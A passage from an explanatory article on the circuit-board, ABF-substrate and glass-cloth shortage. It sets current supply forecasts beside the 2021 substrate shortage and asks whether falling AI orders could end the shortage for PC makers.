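| Global Electronics Association | Circuit boards | Mid-2028 |
| DIGITIMES | ABF substrates | 2029 |

Bech's date is for the first increase in capacity. Manufacturers then have to turn the new cloth into laminate and boards, so PC makers would notice the increase some months later. If Bech and the association are both right, board supply would improve noticeably about half a year after the first extra cloth is made, which is a plausible delay.

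### What happened after 2021

The 2021 ABF substrate shortage is the closest precedent, and most forecasts of its length were wrong. Wu and Mochizuki quote a Nan Ya PCB spokesman who expected demand to exceed supply until 2023, while their unnamed sources expected the shortage to last until at least 2025. Substrate sales fell by more than a quarter in 2023, so Nan Ya's forecast was closer.

The forecasts depended on a small difference between two large growth rates. Citigroup's analysts expected supply to grow by 16% a year through 2024 and demand by 18 to 19%. If supply and demand had started equal, supply would have been 5 to 7% short after three years. A modest drop in orders could turn that into a surplus, and the actual drop was much larger. The 20% shortfall Chien forecasts for 2027 leaves more room for error, but duplicate orders could account for a large part of it.

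Several of the reasons people now give for expecting this shortage to last also applied in 2021. Substrate makers had been reluctant to invest because of earlier slumps, AMD was paying for capacity of its own, and customers were reserving supply years ahead, but none of this prevented the fall in 2023.

PC demand helped cause the 2021 shortage, so the later fall in PC sales helped end it. This time PC sales have already fallen by a fifth in a year and boards are still scarce, so it would take a fall in AI orders to have the same effect. Nvidia has also committed far more money to its suppliers than AMD is known to have committed during the 2021 shortage, which makes it more expensive to back out. But a few hyperscalers now account for much of the demand, and if two or three of them cut their budgets in the same quarter, orders could fall faster than they did when millions of people stopped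 buying PCs.

In 2021 the main problem was too few substrate factories, but now glass cloth and other materials are short as well. Glass production takes longer to expand than substrate production, so new supply is less likely to end this shortage early.

If AI orders fell in 2027, PC makers could benefit within months, because laminate makers and weavers can switch back to ordinary grades quickly. Memory would probably get cheaper at the same time, so HP and Dell would want more boards just as they became easier to buy.
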